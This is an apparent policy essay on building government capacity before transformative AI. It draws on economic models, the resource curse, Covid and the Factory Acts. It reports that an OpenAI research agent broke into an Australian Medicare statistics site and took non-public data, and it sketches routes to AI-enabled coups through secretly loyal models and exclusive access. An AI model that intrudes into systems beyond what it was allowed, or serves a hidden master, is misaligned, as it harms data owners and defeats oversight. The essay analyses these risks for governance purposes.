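Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value". Suppose a government must choose between a strict rule and a light rule for advanced AI, and each is equally likely to be right. The right rule is worth 100. The wrong rule is worth nothing, and so is having no rule when AI arrives. A guess today is then worth 50. Waiting costs 10, because of harm in the meantime, but gives the government a chance to find out which rule is right. (These figures are invented.)

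| Chance of picking the right rule after waiting | Chance of acting in time | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, no better than a guess | 100% | 40 |
| 100% | 50% | 40 |
| 75% | 75% | 46 |
| 90% | 90% | 71 |
| 100% | 100% | 90 |

Waiting is better than guessing only if the chance of learning what to do, multiplied by the chance of acting in time, is more than 60%. A government that is certain to learn what to do but has an even chance of acting too late would do better to guess today. Raising both chances from 75% to 90% adds about 25 units, which is the value of preparation in the example. A fast takeoff would lower both chances, since officials would have less time to learn and act.

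The example assumes the government cannot change a rule once it has chosen one. If changing it were easy, the best plan would be to adopt a rule now and correct it later. Winter and Bullock think regulation is harder to change than people expect, so they prefer to wait.

The example also assumes that officials could enforce a rule adopted today, but they may not be able to. In the podcast discussion *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) raised the concern that Europe's precautionary approach could produce rules that regulators lack the expertise to enforce. If so, capacity also makes early regulation more valuable, and a government should build it whether it regulates now or waits. A reader of Bullock's article similarly distinguished building the capacity to act from deciding when to use it, and thought the decision would be harder.

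### The 5 percent claim

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They argue that a 5% chance of some positive impact on such an important transition would justify a measure's cost a thousand times over, even with a 95% chance that the money would be wasted.

A rough calculation supports part of this. Watney estimates that running a fully capable Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US body that tests AI models, would cost about $84 million a year. If a year of its work has a 5% chance of helping, that help must be worth about $1.7 billion for the center to break even. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, the help would have to be worth $1.7 trillion, more than 1% of annual world output. Preventing a catastrophe could easily be worth that much, but "some positive impact" might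 be worth far less.

Breaking even also shows only that a measure is better than doing nothing. A 20-year court reform, a testing laboratory and a law to protect whistleblowers could all pass that test. A government cannot do everything at once, because few engineers who understand advanced AI want to work for it and a legislature has time for only a few major bills. Suppose the laboratory has a 20% chance of helping, the court reform has a 5% chance, and the help would be equally valuable. If they cost the same, the laboratory has four times the expected benefit, although the claim would justify both.

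The claim also assumes that a failed measure does no harm. Suppose success is worth 100 units and failure does damage worth only 6. With a 5% chance of success, the expected gain is 5 units and the expected damage is 5.7, so the government should not adopt the measure. Winter and Bullock limit their claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but people often disagree about which measures those are. The assumption is reasonable for whistleblower protection but much less so for emergency powers over AI companies, which Winter and Bullock leave off their list because governments could abuse those powers.

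### Markets, private regulators and strict rules

Winter and Bullock share much of the distrust of regulators felt by critics who would leave AI to the market, and they blame excessive rules on nuclear power for many deaths from air pollution. But they expect the public to demand regulation once AI begins to transform society or threaten national security, and an unprepared government to respond with harsh or clumsy rules. They conclude that even an AI company that dislikes regulation should want competent regulators. That is a good reason for companies to accept reporting rules and testing, though a competent regulator might also step in sooner than they would like.

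Others want private organisations to do most of the regulating. The policy analyst Dean Ball has proposed such a scheme, and so have Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Private regulators would compete to oversee AI companies, and the government would license the regulators it judged fit. Winter and Bullock reply that somebody in government must still be able to recognise a bad regulator and take away its licence. A group of companies also has no legal power to make a reckless competitor follow its standards. Private regulation therefore needs a competent public office, but the office could be quite small.

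Bullock adds that preparation is compatible with making AI companies pay for the harm they cause, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed. Such a system would give courts more work, which would make ordinary court reform more valuable if it came in time.

Winter and Bullock have more trouble with people who want strict rules now, such as a law that bans a new model until its developer proves it safe. They argue that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, the United States passed a law on home audio recording, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. They also argue that authoritarian states would continue AI research if democracies stopped, that AI might prevent a war or a pandemic, and that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

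The last of these arguments is weak. If transformative AI is as unpredictable as their second premise states, the record of past technologies is a poor guide to it. Waiting could also be the irreversible choice, because a government that waits for clear evidence may no longer be able to control the systems or their owners. Winter and Bullock argue more convincingly that supporters of strict rules should back preparation anyway, because it could become law soon, while a treaty banning frontier AI development has no realistic chance of doing so. They accept that this is a reason to support building capacity, but not to stop campaigning for strict rules.

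In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire at will the members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices privacy and some uses of AI. A reader of Bullock's article thought this would make it very difficult for the agency to build up expert staff. If each new president can replace an agency's leaders, the government may lose much of its capacity before it is needed.

### Many decisions and sudden openings

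Watney does not expect one treaty, law or technical breakthrough to settle how AI turns out. The title of Watney's essay comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1955 could recommend only "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" for surviving nuclear weapons. AI safety researchers have already changed their views on at least one important point. According to Watney, two or three years ago they favoured including their own safety work in models' training text, so that models would understand what people wanted. Many now want to leave it out, because it can also teach models how to evade safeguards. A law that had required its inclusion would now be enforcing a practice that many researchers oppose.

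If Watney is right, a small improvement in judgement could matter a great deal. Suppose a government faces 20 major decisions about AI, each with a 2% chance of an irreversible mistake. It has about a 67% chance of avoiding all such mistakes. If better advice cuts the risk to 1% per decision, that chance rises to 82%. These figures are again invented, and the calculation treats the decisions as independent. An institution that is ready only for the last ten decisions still provides roughly half of that gain, so a late start is less damaging than if everything depended on a single choice.

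But some of these decisions will probably come in a rush. Political scientists describe long periods in which policy hardly changes, broken by short ones, often called policy windows, in which a great deal changes at once. Much of the US system for defending against biological attacks, for example, dates from the months after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. Watney expects at least one such window for AI, perhaps after a major cyberattack or a sudden advance by a Chinese laboratory.

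Nobody can choose when a policy window will open, so Watney wants people to prepare before it does. They should draft the exact wording of laws, work out how agencies would carry them out, and train experts who already know the legislators and their staff. Otherwise, politicians will use whatever is available, which may be a symbolic gesture or a text written by the industry. The preparation should also involve both parties, so that the next administration has less reason to undo the result.

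This kind of work suits short timelines, because a team can draft a bill in months and the bill is useful as soon as a window opens. But a window may not open before transformative AI arrives. Watney, who leads a grantmaking team that funds such work, also has a professional interest in the conclusion. Two events in 2026 provide some independent evidence.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, it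 got into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

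About 92 days therefore passed between the breach and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office, 83 of them before OpenAI's email. The most obvious missing capacity was a legal requirement for AI companies to report such incidents. Australia may introduce one in laws planned for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). A rule that allowed 72 hours from discovery would have brought the email forward by about 26 days. It would not have shortened the first eight weeks, when OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach either. Shortening that period would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely or Services Australia to detect the intrusion itself.

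Some of the government's existing capacity did not work well. Australia had an AI Safety Institute, but nobody brought it in for nine days. Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* describes a 2024 audit that rated Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective". Weeks before the breach, *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, from the government's Protective Security Policy Framework, warned agencies that advanced AI was creating a "vulnerability storm". The government did not order departments to urgently review their outdated computer systems until after the breach, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports.

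The breach opened a policy window. By 10 November the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported plans for a new regulator. But the recommendation on reporting is only to "consider" making it mandatory, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Winter and Bullock had recommended reporting rules in April. If a bill had been ready, Australian officials could have introduced it while the public was paying attention.

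Most of what was missing could have been in place within a year. Arranging a named contact at each AI company and writing a rule for alerting the AI Safety Institute would take weeks. Replacing old computer systems takes much longer, and might not be finished in time if transformative AI arrives soon.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

In the second case the government was better prepared. While testing their own unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption that internet security relies on. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose (Anthropic, 2026). They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how prompt they were.

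Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American counterpart through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

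This stage required three kinds of capacity, and all of them existed. The companies could report a dangerous secret to officials who knew how to keep it. Governments had mathematicians who could understand the problem. And there was a replacement for the weak algorithms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had asked cryptographers for proposals in 2016, and in 2024 it published the first finished "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

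The cryptographers were preparing for quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption. Nobody knew when such machines would arrive, and some people doubted they ever would. The work proved useful against a different danger that arrived first. Winter and Bullock have this sort of benefit in mind when they recommend measures that help in many possible futures, although one success does not show how often such measures help. The new standards may also need replacing in time. Separate research by Anthropic, published a few days earlier, described a theoretical quantum attack that lowered the company's long-term confidence in the kind of mathematics behind some of the standards.

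The capacity to put the new standards into use is still incomplete. Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, according to Whitehouse, and people with up-to-date devices will get it automatically. Older government and military systems are harder to change, and some may need new hardware. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a presidential order from June gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their systems by the middle of 2027. The National Security Agency has urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up at once, but Britain has kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. If transformative AI arrives before then, governments will have good replacements for their old encryption, but some important systems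 will not yet use them.

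## Evidence from oil windfalls, pandemics and industrialisation

The Medicare breach and the flaws in encryption each tested a handful of agencies for a few months. Oil booms, the Covid pandemic and the industrial revolution strained whole societies, which began with institutions of very different quality. If good institutions matter more during an upheaval, countries that already had them should have fared better in these shocks.

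### Oil, minerals and growth

Between 1965 and 1990, countries that relied on exporting raw materials tended to grow more slowly than others, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner, who did much to establish the pattern, blamed "Dutch disease", in which a resource boom crowds out manufacturing, and thought institutions had little to do with it. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) used the same data in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* to argue that a country's institutions determine whether it suffers from the curse.

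In their model, business people choose between producing goods and "grabbing", which means living off resource income through influence, corruption or force. Institutions determine how much of that income a producer gets compared with a grabber. Where courts are weak and officials take bribes, grabbers get nearly all of it. Everyone keeps producing only if a producer's share, as a fraction of a grabber's, is at least

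**resource income ÷ (resource income + total profits if everyone produces)**

Suppose total profits would be 100. If resource income is 50, each producer must get at least a third as much of that income as a grabber would. If resource income is 100, each producer must get at least half as much. So institutions that cope with a small windfall may fail under a larger one.

Extra resource income makes the country richer if it is above the threshold and poorer if it is below. It becomes poorer because every producer who turns to grabbing also stops adding to demand for other firms' goods. This makes production less profitable for the remaining producers, and more of them stop producing.

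Mehlum and colleagues tested this on 87 countries. They scored institutions from 0 to 1 by averaging ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. They estimated how growth depended on primary exports as a share of national income in 1970, the institutional score, and the product of the two, controlling for initial income, openness to trade and investment. The estimated effect of resources on growth was −14.34 plus 15.40 times the institutional score, which is negative for any country scoring below 0.93. They counted only 15 countries with scores high enough to avoid a negative effect.

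The multiplied term is direct evidence on whether a shock makes institutions more valuable. In a country whose primary exports are 24% of its income, raising the institutional score by 0.1 adds 0.37 percentage points more to yearly growth than it would in a country with no such exports. This extra growth slowly adds up to a substantial gain, making the country about 10% richer after 25 years.

Norway and Venezuela illustrate the contrast:

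| | Norway | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional score | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Primary exports as a share of national income, 1970 | 10% | 24% |
| Openness to trade (0 to 1) | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Investment as a share of GDP | 32.5% | 22.2% |
| Yearly growth per person, 1965–1990 | 3.05% | −0.84% |

Venezuela began the period about a third richer than Norway and ended it about half as rich. But in the regression, resources and institutions account for only about 0.9 percentage points of the difference in yearly growth, while openness and investment account for about 3.2. Good institutions may have encouraged both openness and investment. Norway's 10% also includes no oil, because its first oil field started producing only in 1971.

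The study cannot establish that good institutions came before growth. The ratings began only in the early 1980s, so some countries may have scored well because they had already grown. When the researchers left out African countries, the interaction term fell to 11.01 and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. When they counted only minerals, which are easier to loot than farmland, it was nearly double the original estimate. Botswana, one of their success stories, scored 0.70, well below the 0.93 threshold, and still grew by 5.7% a year.

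### Is there a resource curse?

Economists still disagree about the resource curse. Brunnschweiler and Bulte, in *The resource curse revisited and revised* (2008), suggested that it might be a "red herring". A country can depend on raw materials because it has failed to develop other industries, so a high share of resource exports may result from weak growth. When they separated this dependence from the value of the resources in the ground, they found that dependence did not slow growth and that resource wealth increased it.

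Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010), in *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, found an error in the data behind that result and several statistical weaknesses. They also pointed out that the figures for underground wealth were proportional to current resource income, so using them did not avoid the original problem.

Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, collected 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40% of papers found that resources harmed growth, 40% found no effect and 20% found a benefit. After allowing for differences in method and for journals' preference for striking results, Havranek and his colleagues found only weak support for a resource curse. But countries with better institutions tend to gain much more from their resources, according to a summary of the research on GlobalDev. The evidence that institutions affect what a country gets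 from a windfall is therefore stronger than the evidence that windfalls are usually harmful.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), used data going back to 1800 and found no sign that resources kept countries authoritarian. Andersen and Ross, in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), reran the analysis and found the same, but only for the period up to the 1970s. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The likely reason is that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on them, after which oil money helped rulers stay in power.

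Institutions that existed before the shock seem to have helped here too. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied 12 countries after their oil discoveries peaked, when new finds begin to decline. They compared each with a weighted mix of countries that had followed a similar path until then. India and Colombia, already fairly democratic, showed no significant change. Gabon went through political reforms, and the other nine became less democratic than their comparison groups. This gives some support for building institutions early, but it rests on only two democracies. Timor-Leste is a counterexample, because it became a stable democracy despite depending heavily on oil and starting with poor institutions.

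### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that advanced AI could do to many countries what oil did to some. In their account, governments look after ordinary people because those people bring in revenue and can remove leaders by voting or rebelling. Schools and courts partly pay for themselves because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to pay for schools and courts.

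*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies began to supply a similar share elsewhere, the curse might be taking hold. The share alone would not prove it, because Norway relies on oil and still pays for good schools.

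Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a competent bureaucracy and little corruption when it found oil, but it still took more than two decades to decide what to do with the money. It created a state oil company in 1972, three years after the first large discovery, but did not establish its oil fund until 1990 and paid nothing into it until 1996.

Some autocrats also share their oil wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths were still 109 per thousand. Eibl and Hertog argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that rulers of oil states provide welfare when they fear subversion, as Oman's did in the 1960s and 1970s. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with advanced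 AI, because surveillance and autonomous drones could protect a ruler from revolt. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

The comparison with oil has limits. A country's oil lies under its own territory, but most countries have no leading AI company. If AI replaced their workers, their governments would lose income tax revenue and get no windfall to make up for it. They would have trouble paying for schools even if they wanted to.

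The governments that do have such companies might not capture the profits either. Oil strengthened rulers after they took control of it from foreign firms. If AI companies instead kept most of their gains, a country might have more to fear from them than from the state. Competition could also push down the price of AI until most of the benefit went to its users, leaving little profit to capture.

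The most important difference is that citizens who earn nothing can still vote, so in a working democracy governments would have a reason to care about people even if they no longer depended on their work. But oil rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, and AI might replace those as well. Some researchers fear a broader loss of human influence, which they call gradual disempowerment. If the argument is right, the best time to settle who will tax and own AI profits is while governments still depend on their citizens' work. Passing a tax law takes far less time than building a civil service like Norway's.

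### What predicted Covid infections and deaths

Covid reached almost every country within months, much faster than oil wealth, which accumulates over decades. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They estimated how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died, and adjusted both for conditions such as age, climate and national income. They then checked whether the remaining differences between countries were associated with more than two dozen measures of preparedness, health care, government and society.

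| Measure | Infections | Share of infected people who died |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness scores | No clear link | No clear link |
| Government effectiveness and state fragility | No clear link | No clear link |
| Electoral democracy | No clear link | No clear link |
| Trust in government | Fewer where trust was higher | No clear link |
| Trust in other people | Fewer where trust was higher | No clear link |
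| Government corruption | More where corruption was higher | No clear link |

If higher trust caused lower infection rates, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40%. In upper-middle-income and rich countries, more people also got vaccinated where trust was higher and corruption lower. Age explained almost half of the variation in the share of infected people who died, far more than politics did.

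These results are evidence against the view that capable states perform better in a crisis, but they do not rule it out. Because Bollyky and colleagues tested so many measures, they required very strong evidence before counting any link as significant, and so could have missed a moderate benefit. They also adjusted for national income, which may have removed part of the effect of good government, since capable states tend to be richer.

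Liang, Tseng and colleagues (2020) did find such an effect in *Covid-19 mortality is negatively associated with test number and government effectiveness*, which examined 169 countries early in the pandemic. Countries with more effective governments had fewer deaths per 100 confirmed cases, even after allowing for testing, hospital beds and the share of people over 65. But confirmed cases are a poor guide to infections, and a government can look better on this measure by finding more mild cases. The later study deserves more weight because it used better estimates and covered a much longer period.

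### Why the preparedness scores failed

In 2019 the United States ranked first on the Global Health Security Index, one of the main measures of pandemic preparedness, but it then had one of the worst Covid-19 death rates among rich countries. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic ranked low but did fairly well after adjustment. Even if a country scores well for its laboratories and emergency plan, we can't tell from the score whether the president will follow the plan or the public will cooperate.

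The designers did not intend these scores to predict outcomes either. The World Health Organization's voluntary assessments help each country find gaps in its own defences, and were never meant to rank countries. A laboratory that made little difference against Covid might matter a lot against another disease.

Differences in record-keeping may also hide the benefit of preparation. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues found that better-prepared countries kept fuller records of infections and deaths, which makes them look worse in raw comparisons. Some of the same researchers had reported in 2023 that countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths after adjustment for age. Bollyky and colleagues had also corrected for missing deaths, but they had to rely on a model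 where records were poor. They estimated 988 infections per 1,000 people in Afghanistan, with a range of 507 to 1,111.

A country's readiness for AI would be just as easy to mismeasure. An index that counts agencies would have given Australia credit for its AI Safety Institute, even though nobody told the institute about the Medicare breach for nine days. A drill in which officials have to contact a company and stop a system within a day would be a better test than a list of agencies.

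Trust may be less important for some AI problems than it was for Covid, because a government can give orders to a few AI companies without needing millions of people to change their behaviour. Trust would still matter if a government had to persuade the public that a video of its leader was fake, or to accept the sudden shutdown of a service they used every day. Governments can win some trust during an emergency. In Liberia's Ebola epidemic, officials trained pastors, imams and youth leaders to visit households daily and find the sick, which took much less time than reforming the health ministry.

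### Britain before and after the factory

When Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, Britain already had a strong Parliament, independent courts and an unusually good tax service. John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989) traces the growth of the excise, which taxed goods such as beer and salt, from about 1,200 full-time officials in 1690 to 4,900 by the early 1780s. Most of the revenue went on war and debt, so Britain had not built this capacity to prepare for industrialisation.

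Parliament was also good at changing property rights. Landowners and merchants could ask it for a law to enclose fields, dig a canal or charge tolls on a road. *Property Rights and Parliament in Industrializing Britain* (Dan Bogart and Gary Richardson, 2011) found that Parliament passed more of these laws when demand for them rose. By the 1830s, about a thousand local trusts ran some 20,000 miles of toll roads.

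These institutions helped Britain to industrialise, but they did much less for mill workers. The economic historian Robert Allen calculates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. The government could act quickly when it wanted to. In 1812, a year after workers known as Luddites began smashing textile machines, Parliament made this punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. Manchester, the centre of the cotton trade, had no member of Parliament until 1832.

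Protection for workers came much more slowly:

| Year | What the law did | Years after Cromford |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Limited poor apprentices in textile mills to 12 hours a day, with unpaid local visitors to check | 31 |
| 1819 | Barred children under nine from cotton mills, but provided no inspectors | 48 |
| 1833 | Limited children aged 9 to 12 in most textile mills to nine hours a day and created four professional inspectors | 62 |
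| 1847 | Limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day | 76 |
| 1867 | Extended factory rules to many other industries | 96 |

Mill owners largely ignored the first two laws. The inspectors appointed in 1833 made enforcement possible, but there were only four of them for several thousand mills, and they often could not tell how old a child was. Doctors had to guess from a child's height or teeth. Parliament could create an inspectorate in one year, but the inspectors needed birth records, which took nine years to become useful. England and Wales began to register births centrally only in 1837, so the first children with such a record did not turn nine until 1846.

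Economic historians disagree about how much the inspectors achieved. Clark Nardinelli argued in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that rising incomes and new machinery were already reducing child labour in textiles, and that the 1833 act only sped up the decline. If he is right, people may credit an institution that arrives late with a change that was already under way.

One older institution did protect the poor. Since 1601, English parishes had been legally obliged to support people who could not support themselves, and by the early nineteenth century this cost about 2% of national income. But in 1834, midway through industrialisation, Parliament made relief much harsher and tried to confine it to workhouses, so having the institution beforehand did not guarantee that it would keep protecting the poor well.

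Countries that industrialised later could copy Britain's laws within a few years. Prussia restricted child labour in factories in 1839 and France did so in 1841, both at an earlier stage of industrialisation than Britain had. But France had no paid national inspectorate to enforce its law until 1874, more than three decades later.

### Confounding, few cases and speed

Countries with good institutions usually have other advantages too. Norway and Denmark are rich, trusting, well educated and well governed, and each of these qualities helps to sustain the others. A regression can adjust for income or schooling, but it cannot reliably separate causes that have developed together for a century. None of the 15 countries whose institutions were good enough to escape the resource curse was poor in 1965. The data include no poor country with courts like Norway's, so it is unclear whether such courts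 would help a poor country a lot or not at all.

There are also fewer independent cases than there appear to be. Covid struck 177 countries, but it was one virus, and different national qualities might have mattered against another. Britain is the only case of a country industrialising first. Historians can follow the Factory Acts in detail, but they cannot test whether wages would have risen sooner if more people had been able to vote or factory inspections had begun earlier.

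The clearest evidence that institutions help comes from oil windfalls and industrialisation, when governments had decades to use their institutions. General measures of state capacity predicted very little in the pandemic, the fastest of the three shocks. One comparison cannot establish that speed was the reason, but it weakens the case for expecting general reform to help much during the transition if AI takes off fast.

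Demis Hassabis expects AI to bring change ten times as fast as the industrial revolution. At that pace, the 62 years between Cromford and the first professional inspectors would shrink to about six. A government could set up an inspectorate in that time, but Britain first passed two laws that failed, and it would have had about three years to learn from them.

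## Whether a stronger state protects democracy or endangers it

The British government needed state capacity both to send soldiers against the Luddites and, about two decades later, to appoint professional inspectors to protect mill workers. A country that strengthens its government before transformative AI arrives may get better inspectors, better-equipped soldiers or both, and somebody outside the government has to be able to stop it from misusing them.

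### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty depends on a balance between the power of the state and the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise, protest, vote and hold officials to account. Where the state is too weak (an "absent Leviathan"), people live at the mercy of feuds, warlords or stifling customs. A state far stronger than society becomes a "despotic Leviathan". Liberty survives only in the corridor between the two, and a country stays there only if state and society keep growing stronger together.

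Ancient Athens is one of their examples. Reformers improved the city's laws and made its government more organised, but they also gave citizens more power. Solon ended the enslavement of Athenians for debt, and a later reform let citizens vote to exile a politician who was becoming too powerful.

In a mathematical version of the theory, state and society both invest in power. Each gains most from investing when they are evenly matched, because a small addition can decide who prevails. Once one side is far ahead, the other has little reason to keep investing, so the gap becomes permanent. If that is right, a sudden jump in the state's power is more dangerous than slow growth of the same size, because the public falls too far behind before it can respond.

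The theory is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of society's power that is separate from how free a country is. That makes it easy to place any country inside or outside the corridor after the fact. The theory is still useful to reformers because it prompts them to ask, for each new government power, what the public gains at the same time to keep that power in check.

### How AI could push a country either way

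Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the theory to AI that can match skilled people at most mental work. (This is Justin Bullock, not Winter's co-author Charlie Bullock.) They look at three channels: the decisions officials make, how agencies are organised, and how the public tells government what to do.

Officials can usually use some judgement in enforcing the law, and many laws depend on this. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall software that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this and police mostly ignore it, but software makes every instance visible. A government that used AI to watch everyone this closely could punish every minor offence, or choose whom to punish, since almost everybody would have broken some rule.

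AI could make enforcement fairer too. The IRS audits many poor families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. Bullock and colleagues point out that more capable AI could consider a family's circumstances and could work through the complicated returns of the rich.

The second channel is organisation. When software makes the decisions, an agency no longer needs hundreds of local officials who each handle their own cases, and a small group at the centre can control the whole system. Bullock and colleagues think this centralisation may be the most important danger they list for agencies. They also hope AI would carry out a legislature's wishes more faithfully than human officials do. But that faithfulness is dangerous when a president who is breaking the law gives the instructions, because the public then depends on officials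 to delay carrying them out.

The third channel is democratic input. Researchers have begun to test "digital twins", AI models that predict how a particular citizen would vote and might stand in for people too busy to study an issue. If twins were right 99% of the time, random mistakes would largely cancel out, but mistakes that all favoured one side would shift the margin by two percentage points, more than the gap in the popular vote at the 2024 US presidential election. People who delegate their votes may also lose the habit of taking part.

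AI could instead leave the state too weak to govern. If companies, criminals and ordinary people adopt it faster than governments do, they could build financial arrangements too complex to tax, create convincing false identities, and deploy so many AI agents that officials lose track of who is doing what. Malicious groups could use the same tools to disrupt elections or organise an insurgency.

Bullock and colleagues describe how each outcome could happen but don't estimate which is more likely. Both could happen in the same country. The Department of Defense held most federal AI contracts when Vaintrob studied them, while civilian agencies lagged well behind. The United States could end up with powerful military AI and a regulator that can't tell what AI companies are doing.

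### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence that AI helps autocrats comes from a study of Chinese cities, *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. In the quarter after unrest in their area, local governments bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

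It is harder to tell whether facial recognition worked, because officials buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and his colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that would normally bring people out to protest led to less unrest where governments had already invested heavily in the technology.

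The companies benefited too, producing about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers, in the two years after winning a government facial-recognition contract than before it. Spending on repression can therefore pay for better AI, which then makes repression easier.

The weather test is indirect, and records of unrest in China are incomplete because the government censors news. A city that gets better at controlling crowds may also get better at hiding protests. China also had a powerful state and a weak society before it bought these cameras, so the study supports the claim that AI can entrench an autocracy but provides much less evidence about whether AI could turn a democracy into one. In democracies, the public can restrict this technology, as San Francisco did in 2019 when it banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition.

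### Orders that people can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly, and some officers did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out of the building. Less than three hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, partly credited the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

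One person's refusal is often not enough to stop an order. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and the troops went in under other officers.

Refusing illegal orders protects the public mainly because carrying them out takes many people. Suppose a president needs ten army units to seize the capital, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If one AI model controlled all ten units and had the same 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey would be 80%. Real units watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but copies of one model are much more alike than any two army units.

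Officials who object to an order can resign, leak documents, delay or testify about it later. A leader who worries about this may never give the order. Replacing soldiers and officials with obedient AI removes that worry, even if no one intended the change to affect democracy.

### Routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from this dependence on other people and describes three ways AI could let a small group take power without broad support.

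- **Open loyalty.** A head of government could fill the armed forces and the civil service with AI systems built to obey the person at the top, and then order them to ignore the courts or the legislature.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company, or a spy, could train a model to serve a hidden master. The model would behave normally while the government adopted it. If AI systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
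- **Exclusive access.** The leaders of an AI project could keep its best systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, hack opponents or design weapons, while everyone else had much weaker AI.

A group could combine these methods. For example, a president might get exclusive access to AI from a friendly company and use it to weaken the courts and the opposition over several years. Established democracies have more often lost their freedom this way, to elected leaders, than to soldiers, so this may be the most realistic threat to them. A fast takeoff makes exclusive access more dangerous, because a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger gap in ability.

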